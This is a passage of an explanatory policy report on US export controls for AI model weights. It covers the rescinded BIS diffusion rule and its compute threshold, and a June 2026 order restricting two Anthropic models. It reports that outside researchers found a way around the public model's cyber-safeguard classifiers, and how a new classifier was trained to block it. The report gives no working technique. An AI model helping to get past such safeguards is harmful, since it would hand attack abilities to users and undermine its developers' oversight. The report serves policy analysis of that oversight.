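The first model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after BIS issued the rule. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's detailed list of large models, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has only one other numerical estimate above the threshold, 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI labels that figure speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may have been under the threshold. Both models were closed at release.

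The largest open model on the list is Llama 3.1 405B, at less than two-fifths of the threshold. On these figures, BIS was right that no known open model had reached 10^26, and Note 2 would not yet have exempted any closed model that the entry covered.

The true number of models above the line in mid-2025 may have been higher. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for several leading closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their developers disclosed too little. It says only that they probably took more than 10^25 operations to train.

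Extending the trend, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. BIS chose the threshold to cover the next generation of frontier models, but within five years it would also have covered many ordinary ones. Under the rule, only strong open releases would have raised the threshold automatically. If open developers had stopped publishing, it would have stayed at 10^26 until BIS changed it, and more closed models would have come under the control each year.

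### How well compute has held up as a measure

Developers know how much compute they used, but M has to be estimated, and such estimates are rough. Epoch AI faces a similar problem when a developer publishes benchmark scores but no training details. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known and uses it to estimate compute from the scores. When it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, when the real number was 7.9 × 10^24.

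An error of that size could decide whether a company needed a licence. If officials estimated M at 2 × 10^26 and were wrong by a factor of 2.2, the correct value could be as high as 4.4 × 10^26 or as low as 9 × 10^25, at which Note 2 would exempt nothing.

Changes in training methods cause a deeper difficulty. Suppose M is 2 × 10^26 and a company has a private training method that needs half as many operations as published ones. With 1.5 × 10^26 operations, it can train a model that others would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match. That model is more capable than any open model and well worth stealing, but Note 2 exempts it because its training used fewer than M operations.

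The test can also make the opposite error and control a model that BIS meant to exempt. A company might train a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, using methods that soon become outdated. A year later, someone publishes a better model, which the best published methods could match with 2 × 10^26 operations. The older model remains controlled even though anyone can download a better one. BIS had promised in the preamble to exempt closed models weaker than the best open model, but the binding text would not have exempted this one.

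The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to protect developers from one effect of better training methods. Note 2 provided that M "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so an exempt model would not come under the control a year later because someone had found a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. But new models could use the more efficient method too, so they could exceed the best open model's abilities with fewer than M operations and remain exempt.

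Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, further weakened the link between training compute and ability. Some of their performance comes from operations they carry out while answering, but the rule counted only operations used in training. Epoch AI does not infer these models' training compute from their benchmark scores, because the extra computation during use may break the usual relationship. Note 2 relied on benchmark scores to identify the best open model, but it did not specify how much computation a model could use during the tests. The same open model might therefore count as the best in the world if allowed an hour to answer, but not if allowed only a few seconds.

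## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what is its legal status now?

The US government withdrew the diffusion rule in two steps. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including ECCN 4E091, as part of a new rule on AI chips. BIS did not replace it with another control on model weights.

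### The announcement of May 2025

The Federal Register published the diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment. Comments and compliance with most of the rule were both due by 15 May, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a note from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS abandoned the rule two days before that deadline. The decision was no surprise, since Nextgov's news report *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* quotes a statement from the week before in which the chip maker Nvidia already described the rule as revoked.

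According to Nextgov, BIS said it withdrew the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with other countries. The diplomatic complaint was about how the rule ranked countries. The law firm Steptoe explains that the rule listed 19 destinations as low-risk and 25 as under embargo, and put all others in a middle tier that could buy only limited quantities of advanced chips. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle tier.

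Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". He promised to share American AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries, which is close to what the Biden administration had wanted from the rule. The two administrations seem to have disagreed less about that aim than about which countries to trust and whether to settle the matter in one general rule.

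The announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates, another middle-tier country. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster in the following weeks, mentions press reports of a joint plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus there, which would involve exporting hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Steptoe noted speculation that the administration might bring chip controls into its trade talks, where middle-tier countries could bargain for better access.

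### Objections to the chip quotas and to the weights control

Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, arguing that it would manipulate markets and undermine American technological leadership. Lisa Su, chief executive of its rival AMD, told a Senate committee that the company was "happy" to see the rule go and wanted simple rules that protected American technology while letting allies use it. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", but added that this did not mean having no guardrails.

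Steptoe reports that several prominent AI and technology firms publicly criticised the rule for holding back American business without addressing the security concerns, while other AI companies publicly supported it. Morrison Foerster summarises the critics' economic argument that such broad restrictions would weaken demand for American technology and allow foreign competitors to fill the gap and catch up. Allied and partner governments also protested, according to the firm's later note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

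This economic argument is mainly about chips. A country that can't buy enough of Nvidia's chips may buy Huawei's, and the revenue helps Huawei build better ones. Nvidia and AMD don't sell frontier model weights. The developers that hold those weights had little to gain commercially from fighting 4E091, which may help explain why the chip quotas dominated the debate.

The diplomatic objection does apply to the weights control, because that control also treated Polish and Brazilian cloud companies less favourably than their German competitors.

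In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) also attacks the weights control directly, calling it "a classic central-planning overreach" that drove allied governments to negotiate with hardware suppliers outside the United States. The control could have had some such effect, since a foreign developer could have escaped BIS's jurisdiction by training its models on other chips. But this mattered only for closed models above the compute threshold, and Epoch AI's data to mid-2025 includes no foreign model with estimated compute that high. The limits on chip purchases gave foreign governments a much more immediate reason to look for other suppliers.

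None of the government's stated reasons dealt with BIS's original worry that weights held abroad could be stolen. Morrison Foerster wrote in a 2025 note that BIS had not specifically addressed the weights control, and that the control might disappear or return in another form.

### The guidance that came with the announcement

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day, all about chips. In them, BIS told companies how it would apply its existing rules, but it did not change the regulations.

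One dealt with chips used to train AI models. Part 744 of the regulations requires a licence to export any item that the exporter knows may serve certain military-intelligence purposes or help make weapons of mass destruction. BIS warned that this requirement could cover advanced chips used to train a model for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster breaks the test into two steps. The exporter first asks whether the customer will use the chips to train models for such a company. If so, that is a red flag, and the exporter must then consider whether the finished model will be used for one of the forbidden purposes. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring the evidence.

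The same guidance applied to Americans who helped with the training, for instance under a contract. Steptoe points out that BIS could also put foreign companies that trained such models on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations, even if they had broken no rule. Unlike red flag 28 of the diffusion rule, the guidance covered only customers from embargoed countries and depended on the model's purpose rather than its size.

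In the second document, BIS warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend chips, anywhere in the world risked breaking US law, because it presumed their makers had violated export controls in designing or producing them. The third document listed eleven warning signs of chip diversion and the checks sellers should make on new customers. The three documents were meant to make it harder for China to train strong models, but they set no rules for guarding the models American companies had already trained.

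### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

To remove 4E091 from the Commerce Control List, BIS had to publish an amendment in the Federal Register; a press release wasn't enough. Until it published one, the rule remained law on paper, though many people called it rescinded. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* more accurately described the rule as still in effect but unenforced.

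The distinction caused trouble for chip exporters. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going to an office elsewhere. The diffusion rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips to another section and merged it with a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters couldn't be sure whether it had stopped enforcing the older one too.

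BIS answered a year later, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the older requirement still applied and that the "non-enforcement policy" did not cover sales to these companies. Lawyers were still working out how the requirement and the policy fit together in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the "rollback" of the diffusion rule, while Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the non-enforcement policy could not apply to a requirement that predated the rule. BIS was, in effect, enforcing an old requirement through a section that the abandoned rule had rewritten.

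The guidance did not mention weights, but its reasoning suggests fairly clearly that the weights control is not being enforced. BIS described its May 2025 decision as one not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". The weights control was entirely new, so no older requirement remains in its place.

From 15 May 2025 to 19 November 2026, the regulations therefore required a licence for 4E091 weights, but BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement. If the California company had sent such weights to the Brazilian cloud provider without a licence in early 2026, it would have broken the regulation as written and relied on BIS not to enforce it. BIS could have changed its enforcement policy without writing a new rule, so a cautious company might not have sent the weights. The June 2026 order on two hosted models came during this period.

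### The formal removal of 4E091

BIS ended the uncertainty with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS says it never enforced the diffusion rule and is now formalising the rescission it announced in May 2025. Morrison Foerster confirm that the amendments remove 4E091.

Gayed lists the related provisions that BIS removed with it, including the exception for sending weights to trusted organisations, red flag 28 and the definition of "model weights". BIS also deleted the foreign direct product rule for weights but kept the worldwide scope of the corresponding rule for advanced chips. Training a model in France on American chips therefore no longer gives BIS jurisdiction over the model's weights.

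The removal is already in force, though BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027. Reviving the weights control would take another amendment, which BIS could make quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the November rule without prior notice and comment. A later administration could restore 4E091 the same way.

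### The November 2026 chip rule

The rest of the November rule covers chips and their use over the internet. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The release does not mention model weights. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department set out an earlier replacement in March 2026, a tiered licensing system for advanced chips, but dropped it a little over a week later because American AI companies objected.

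BIS wanted to close a gap in its chip controls. Since 2009 it had held that supplying cloud computing power was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them from a data centre in another country.

The new rule requires a licence for the chips themselves. An exporter needs one if it knows the chips will go to a data centre anywhere abroad that will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media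 companies use to choose what to show people.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so 750 such chips would reach the threshold. Running at full speed, they would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by spreading the chips across connected sites.

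BIS also replaced the worldwide licence requirement with a list of destinations. It restored its earlier requirements for countries it already restricted, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. In those five countries, buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. The diffusion rule also used where a company was based to judge whether it could be trusted, but the new rule applies that test only to chips.

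Chip controls can't replace a control on weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, though running it would take a few more. A company that stole the weights could therefore run the model on rented chips at a data centre far below the threshold. The November rule would limit how many copies the company could run and make it harder to train a successor.

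### What still applies to closed weights

Closed weights in the United States remain subject to the EAR until someone publishes them. With 4E091 gone, they are EAR99 unless another entry covers them, so they need no licence for most destinations. The California company can now give a copy to the Brazilian cloud provider without asking BIS, and no longer has to meet the diffusion rule's security standards for a server abroad. Even for a sale to a Chinese company, the model's high capability would not be enough on its own to require a licence.

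A developer might need an export license for other reasons. The provisions on weapons and military intelligence in part 744 cover any item subject to the EAR, including a file of weights, and the buyer might be on the Entity List. These restrictions depend on who receives the weights and what the exporter knows about their intended use. A developer that sends a frontier model to an ordinary commercial customer with poor security could comply with all of them, even if a thief later copies the file.

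## Can export law reach a model that people only use over the internet?

Export law did reach such models in June 2026, for 18 days. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone within hours. Whether the department has the legal power to do this is uncertain. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held for years that people who use software on someone else's server do not receive an export of that software, and a customer's lawsuit over the order ended before a judge could rule.

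### From release to shutdown and back

On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. As S&P Global (2026) describes it, a developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order also gave agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber abilities.

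A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to involve help with a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block any request that didn't look clearly safe, including many harmless ones.

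Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

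This was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one named company that a stated transaction now needs a licence. BIS doesn't publish these letters, and they take effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular customers. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

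To keep the models available to anyone under the requirement, Anthropic would have had to know that each user was in the United States and was a citizen or permanent resident. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including the Americans the letter did not cover. Its older models stayed online. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality and location could have kept serving most Americans, so the worldwide shutdown resulted partly from how little Anthropic knew about its customers.

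Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

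On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users around the world the next day.

### Two accounts of why it happened

The government's side blamed Anthropic for not cooperating. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the administration had asked the company to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly turned to export controls after it refused. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several of the outlet's sources said the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. Officials believed that the bypass gave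 Fable 5's users the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could produce the same results. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call had included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

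In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to take the model down before sending the letter, and Anthropic left it up. The accounts differ on how serious the problem was and whether the company knew enough to fix it.

The public evidence on its seriousness favours Anthropic. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes that, by all accounts, the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own.

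Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government may still have thought them too weak for a model with these abilities, but outsiders can't tell because there is no published standard.

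Some observers suspected that the export order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other developers' models with comparable cyber skills. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The ruling makes the suspicion harder to dismiss, but it doesn't establish why Lutnick acted, because the case concerned a different department and a different law.

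### The powers that Commerce cited

Lutnick cited one provision of the export regulations and one of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

The regulation, § 744.22, is meant to keep US technology from foreign military intelligence services. It applies to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few countries under stricter US restrictions. Under paragraph (b), the Bureau of Industry and Security can tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports if the Bureau sees an unacceptable risk that they will end up with such a service.

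Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the reported cyber abilities of these models gave BIS a factual basis for seeing that risk. The unprecedented step, in its view, was using a provision about certain countries to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The letter therefore applied equally to a Canadian hospital and a Russian spy agency.

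The department could answer that a hosted model is unusually easy to divert. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada or through a front company, and Anthropic has admitted that it couldn't check nationality. When Lutnick withdrew the order, he referred to the models' "diversion risks", which suggests he had a similar argument in mind. That argument would support identity checks on customers at least as well as it supports a worldwide ban.

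Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the Commerce Secretary control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", so using a private letter is not in itself a problem. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), which requires a process involving several departments and a period for public comment.

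In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, because is-informed letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get. He may be right about the is-informed letter, but section 4817 requires the departments to identify the technology before anyone can control it. If they had never identified frontier models, the section would give the order little support.

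Section 4817(b)(4) also forbids controls on anything that a separate emergency-powers law protects, including "informational materials" such as books and films. This limit applies to controls made under section 4817, although the Harvard Law Review essay on the order describes it as one that export law lacks. An argument that a model's answers are informational materials could therefore undermine one of the two powers that Lutnick cited. That argument overlaps with free-speech objections.

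The department might have had a stronger legal position if it had listed the models as controlled technology. The unenforced ECCN 4E091 would not have helped, because it did not restrict API use. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could have used the 0Y521 series, a temporary part of the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified. Every developer could then have learned from the entry which technical features had worried the government.

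### Does a user who gets a reply receive an export?

Even if the department had the power to control these models, it could require a licence only for an export, reexport or transfer of them. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous material a model can produce, and any use of the running model.

The weights fit most easily into export law, but they never left the servers. A control on them would have applied only to Anthropic employees who work with the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been the researchers the company needed to fix the fault.

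For ordinary customers, the question is whether a reply from the model "releases" the technology inside it. The user receives text but doesn't see the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that technology is released only if it is revealed, so briefly seeing an item or merely having potential access to it is not necessarily a release. On that reading, the department could not stop a foreigner in Ohio from using Fable 5.

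BIS has also answered similar questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions to companies that had asked for advice. Mayer Brown notes that industry has widely relied on them and that they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) told a company that renting out computing power is a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any controlled item to the user. The provider therefore doesn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. In 2011, BIS applied the same reasoning to foreign technicians who maintain a cloud provider's systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the provider is not an exporter, so the technicians' work does not make it a deemed exporter either.

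The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the case of a hosted AI model. It concerned an online store whose customers used applications on the seller's server instead of downloading them. The agency concluded that foreign users who sent in data and got results back had not received an export of software.

These opinions help the critics, but they leave more room for export law to cover remote use than the critics suggest. BIS added in 2014 that "there may be export of technology" in such a case, and when it classified model weights in 2025 it called them technology, not software. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. In the 2009 case, the customers ran their own programs on their own data, and the provider could not see what they were doing. Anthropic, by contrast, supplies the model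 that writes the answer, so a user can get new information from it.

According to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, the opinion on foreign technicians covers only their access to customers' content, and a provider might still need a licence to let them see other controlled technology. Lutnick's order therefore had its strongest legal basis where it applied to foreign engineers who could open the weights file, a small group compared with Fable 5's users.

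The 2009 opinion also shows that export law already reaches some hosted services. Under § 744.6 of the regulations, Americans need a licence to provide a service, even one outside the EAR, if they know it will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. So a developer that knew a foreign customer was using its model to make a pathogen would probably need a licence to keep serving them. But this rule depends on what the developer knows about a particular customer, so it can't easily justify cutting off everyone.

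The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests Anthropic could argue that the exclusion for published technology and software applies because the models were already widely available. This defence seems weak because, although anyone could buy access to Fable 5, nobody outside Anthropic could obtain the weights and pass them on, as publication under the EAR normally requires.

### Distillation and dangerous answers

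The department could reply that a user can obtain the technology indirectly through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted its models' abilities this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, each answer might count as part of a release.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. With a lot of effort, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule deliberately excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a chatbot one.

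That comparison works only for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. A broader problem is that distillation produces new weights, which may imitate the original model but aren't a copy of it. Distillation also takes a great many requests, so the risk might justify limits on bulk use or checks on suspicious accounts, but it would not explain a ban on a single question from a Canadian lawyer. Neither side mentions distillation in its account of why the government acted.

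Rozenshtein raises a more promising theory, that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for using controlled cyberattack tools might meet the EAR's definition of technology, as information necessary for using an item. The user plainly receives the answer, so the theory doesn't depend on whether the weights were released.

But this theory would cover particular answers, while Lutnick required a licence for the whole model. He did not name any controlled item that its answers would help someone develop or use, and most requests to a general-purpose model, such as summarising a contract, have nothing to do with any such item. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that users have at most potential access to answers the model hasn't yet written, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

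Rozenshtein sees a way to extend the theory to a blanket ban. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, the department might say it had to block all foreign use as a precaution. The legal case would then depend on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed more than any other fact. The same argument would also apply to any other hosted model with similar abilities and weaker filters, so if the department took the theory seriously, it would have needed to write to other companies too.

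### The bill and the lawsuit

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets the government control. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take it as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access.

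The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A vote in one chamber in 2026 can't determine the meaning of a law that Congress passed in 2018, and legislators sometimes write bills to confirm powers that an agency may already have. BIS's later rule on rented chips, issued in November 2026, is perhaps stronger evidence, because it required a licence for the chips and not for renting them.

The US Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction in a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A closed model on an American server seems to fit this definition well. Someone who runs a published model on their own computer would be unaffected, because published weights aren't under US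 jurisdiction and the user isn't reaching them through a network.

The bill would do less to address objections to how the government used its power in June. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. The bill sets no standard for how dangerous a model must be to be controlled and gives developers no new right to see the evidence. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

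The courts have not settled the matter either. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington to have the order cancelled. Its main argument, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), is that the order went beyond what ECRA and the emergency-powers law allow.

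Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court had ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export. Future orders could also go untested in court, because a developer under pressure has strong reasons to settle quickly. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

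### How the models came back

Anthropic got its permission back after it strengthened its safeguards. Working with the government and Amazon, it trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's figures, the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the new safeguards before Lutnick withdrew the order.

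But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. The 99 per cent figure covers only one technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to such bypasses and expects people to find more.

Lutnick did not say exactly what had changed his mind. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he describes two weeks of work with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which is how a product regulator would talk. Export licensing normally depends on where an item is going and who will receive it, but the negotiations over Fable 5 were about how the model behaved in use. The diffusion rule had required no testing or screening of this kind.

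Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to later models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will report serious bypasses quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The government had no such agreed scale in June. The draft criteria are how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion.

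None of this would have been possible with an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall the copies. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7, generally publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with the same ability were still in unrestricted use. Anthropic says that in its tests, at least some weaker models that Lutnick had not restricted could do everything described in Amazon's report.

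The order's effect on security therefore depends on who was right about the bypass. If the bypass gave the public the full abilities of Mythos 5, which no open model could match, then taking Fable 5 offline removed something attackers could not get elsewhere. If it only let people do what Kimi K2.7 could already do, the order mostly inconvenienced Anthropic's customers.

In either case, Lutnick was controlling access to the model, and the weights did not move. The order cut off a closed model's users without adding protection against theft of the weights.

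### Export controls as a way to discipline laboratories

Officials have since treated the episode as a precedent. In October 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of certain technologies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He also said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back Fable 5, and offered this as proof that the administration would act urgently when it had to.

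BIS can send an is-informed letter the same day, which is an advantage when a model has a dangerous fault that could do harm while officials draft a regulation. Michael's precedents are less helpful to him, because the encryption limits and the deemed-export rule were published regulations that applied to every company, whereas Lutnick's order applied to only one.

Kessler made a similar point to Congress in July, when a member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to join a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. It is hard to call participation voluntary on those terms. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners because the government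 asked it to. According to Mayer Brown, the developer called this a short-term step.

The main objection to such orders is that nobody can predict them. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler responded to calls for more rulemaking by saying he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

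Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay that month, provided that outside experts assessed the model and the law guarded against political favouritism. The June order met neither condition. A developer that wanted to avoid another such order could strengthen its safeguards and show its model to officials early, but it would not know which abilities worried them or how strong the safeguards had to be.

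## Could a government forbid a developer to publish weights?

In the United States, BIS could probably require a licence for publishing weights where foreigners can download them, without new legislation from Congress. It is less clear whether the courts would uphold the requirement. The First Amendment protects free speech, and judges are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. But the courts have not settled whether model weights are speech.

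### What BIS would have to change

BIS wrote the exclusion for published material and can amend it, as it has done three times since June 2016, according to the eCFR. To control publication, BIS would have to add an exception for the weights of certain models and create a new entry on the Commerce Control List to replace 4E091.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also want to settle whether posting a file is an export. The general definition covers sending an item out of the country, but a developer that puts weights on a server in Virginia only makes them available for others to download. For encryption software, BIS already counts posting it on a website that people abroad can reach as an export, unless whoever posts it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers.

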